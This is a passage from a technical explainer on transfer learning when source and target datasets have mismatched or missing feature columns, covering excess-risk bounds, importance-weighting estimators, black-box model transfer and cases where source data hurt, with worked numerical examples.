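The bound on excess risk has two main terms. The first scales roughly as √(d/M), where d is the number of features used and M is the number of target labels. Ignoring constants, with 256 labels this term is about 0.35 for 32 features and 2 for all 1,024. The second term is the length of the component of the best target weights that lies outside the chosen directions, and more target labels do not reduce it.

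A feature with no source signal falls into that second part. In the two-variable regression with d = 1, the method keeps x1 and drops x2, and the excess risk stays at 4 however many target examples the developer labels. Raising d helps little if many directions have no source signal, because step 1 has no basis for choosing among them. Suppose only one of the 1,024 directions predicts the source label and the developer keeps 32. The other 31 are chosen arbitrarily from the remaining 1,023, so on average they capture 3% of the squared weight on the missing direction. If the target varies equally in all of them, the excess risk falls only from 4 to about 3.9.

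Chen and colleagues tested the method on four data sets with 4 to 256 target labels, and report gains of 5–15% over earlier methods such as ordinary linear probing. On artificial data with 20 dimensions, a few directions were enough for small shifts, but keeping all 20 worked best for the largest shift. A developer who suspects a missing direction could use unlabelled data alone to find directions that vary a lot in the target but hardly at all in the source, and add them to the d features.

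### Columns the source never recorded

A column that is always 0 in the source needs different treatment from one that nobody recorded there. Filling an unrecorded column with zeros would let feature augmentation run, but *Learning with Augmented Features for Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation* (2012) points out that padding is not meaningful when the two sets of features do not correspond, and first maps both domains into a common space.

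In the earlier hospital example, both true weights are 1, but a model trained on the source data gives blood pressure a weight of 1.5 because the laboratory test is missing. This weight is the effect of blood pressure plus half the effect of the test. At the target hospital, the developer can keep it and add only the part of the test result that blood pressure does not predict. That leaves one weight to estimate, and the excess risk is again 1/(m − 2).

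Zheng and colleagues generalise this to many features and several sources, each of which lacks some of the target's columns. Their heterogeneous importance weighting estimator works as follows:

1. Split every data set in half.
2. On the first halves, fit initial weights for the target, and fit separate weights for each source using the columns it has.
3. Fill in each source's missing columns with linear predictions from its recorded ones. The covariances for this come from the target and from any other sources that recorded both columns.
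4. For each source, generate artificial labels from the initial target weights plus random noise. Train a classifier to tell these from the source's real labels, given the recorded features. Its odds that an example is artificial serve as that example's importance weight, so source examples that look as if they followed the target's rule count for more.
5. Drop the source examples whose labels lie far from the target model's prediction, or on which the source and target models disagree too much.
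6. Fit the final weights to the second halves of the target data and the remaining source data by weighted least squares, with a penalty on absolute weights if there are many features.
7. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

The squared error in the weight of feature j is of order

(1/N_j) × (1 + g).

N_j is the effective sample size for feature j. It includes the target examples and the retained source examples, whether the feature was recorded or filled in. Source examples are weighted in proportion to how much their recorded or filled-in values vary. The term g accounts for mismatch between the sources and the target. If they disagree strongly, g grows with the number of source examples and cancels their benefit, so the error is of the same order as with target data alone.

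If every source lacks the column, filled-in values should help less than this suggests. Each filled-in test result is then a multiple of the patient's blood pressure, so even data from a million source patients could not separate the effects of the two. The theorem rules out this problem by assuming that the combined data vary by at least some fixed amount in every direction. That assumption eventually fails if the number of source patients keeps growing while the number of target patients stays fixed.

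In one simulation, Zheng and colleagues used 20 target examples with five features and ten sources of 70 examples each. All ten sources recorded the first feature, so it had 20 + 700 = 720 examples, but only one recorded the fifth, which had 90. Their method estimated the weights of both features more accurately than a fit to the target data alone, and the first feature's weight more accurately than the fifth's. Simple pooling did poorly in most settings.

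They also predicted the activity of the gene HES5 in two brain regions from 153 other genes, using 11 other brain tissues as sources, with about 170 samples per tissue. The method had lower prediction errors than a model trained on the target tissue alone, even after they deleted another 30% of the columns from each source.

### Columns missing from the target, and models with other inputs

Zhao and Wang treat the reverse gap, in which the target has labels but lacks a column that the source has, such as a polygenic score. They want to estimate the score's coefficient in the target population. One approach reweights the source so that its labels and shared columns match the target's. Another predicts the missing score and its square from the label and the shared columns. Their estimator combines the two, and it converges to the right answer if either the weights or the predictions come from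 a correct model.

They tested it on 7,919 participants in the UK Biobank, with the 4,928 people under 65 as the source and the 2,991 older people as the target, and hid the older group's polygenic scores for body mass index. The true weight of the score was 1.202 in the younger group and 1.016 in the older one. Reweighting alone was off by 0.187, no better than copying the source weight, while the combined estimator was off by 0.002. Prediction alone did as well as the combined estimator on this data, but it did clearly worse in simulations where the prediction model was wrong.

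This helps show whether a measurement would be worth collecting, but nobody can use the new weight to make predictions for the older group until their scores have been measured. It does not recover a missing direction in the usual sense, because the score must vary in the source.

Kwon and Ham (2026), in *Black-Box Knowledge Transfer across Distinct Feature Sets*, need no source data at all, only a trained model f that they can query. The model expects old features z, and the target has new features x. They also need many unlabelled examples that record both z and x, and a few labelled examples with x. The method rests on splitting the quantity to be learned into two parts:

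E[y | x] = E[f(z) | x] + E[y − f(z) | x].

The first part is the old model's prediction, estimated from the new features. The developer can learn it from the unlabelled pairs, using f(z) as the label. The second part is the portion of the old model's error that the new features can explain, and learning it requires real labels. The developer fits this part to some of the labelled examples and uses the rest to decide whether to keep it.

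If a new feature is unrelated to the old ones, the first part contains no information about it. In the two-variable regression, if the old model uses only x1, the whole effect of x2 is in the second part and has to be estimated from the m target labels, while the unlabelled pairs help with everything else.

Kwon and Ham used this to estimate chlorophyll concentration in the sea from a recent satellite sensor with only 198 labelled measurements. They had models for two older sensors, trained on 12,903 and 3,880 labelled examples, and about 60,000 unlabelled measurements from each older sensor that coincided with the new sensor's. Transfer from either old model gave lower errors than training on the new labels alone, and combining the two gave the lowest errors. Filling in the old sensors' readings and feeding them to the old models did worse than the matching transfer method.

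### When source data hurt

In the two-variable regression, the source stops being helpful once its weight on x1 is too far from the target's. Suppose the two differ by δ. Keeping the source weight adds δ² to the excess risk and also makes w2 slightly harder to estimate, for a total of

δ² + (1 + δ²)/(m − 2),

compared with 2/(m − 3) for a model that uses only target labels. With ten labels, the source helps as long as δ is below 0.38. With 100 labels, δ has to be below 0.10. A source that is worth using at first can therefore become a burden as labels accumulate, if the developer holds on to its weights.

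Missing columns create the same problem even when the true weights agree. In the hospital example, suppose the test rises by 0.8 units per unit of blood pressure at the source hospital, instead of 0.5. The weight learned for blood pressure at the source is then 1.8, and the developer who keeps that weight is off by 0.3. If blood pressure and the noise both have variance 1, the excess risk with ten target labels is 0.23, better than the 0.29 from target labels alone. With 100 target labels, the excess risk is 0.10, about five times the 0.02 from target labels alone.

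The target labels can reveal such a mismatch only if there are enough of them. A developer can hold some back and check whether the source improves predictions, as Kwon and Ham do for the second part of their model. With m labels, this check adds a term of order 1/√m to their bound. Leaving out the constant, the term is 0.32 for ten labels, which is more than the entire excess risk of ignoring the source. With so few labels, the developer has to rely mostly on knowledge of the two domains to decide whether the familiar weights carry over.
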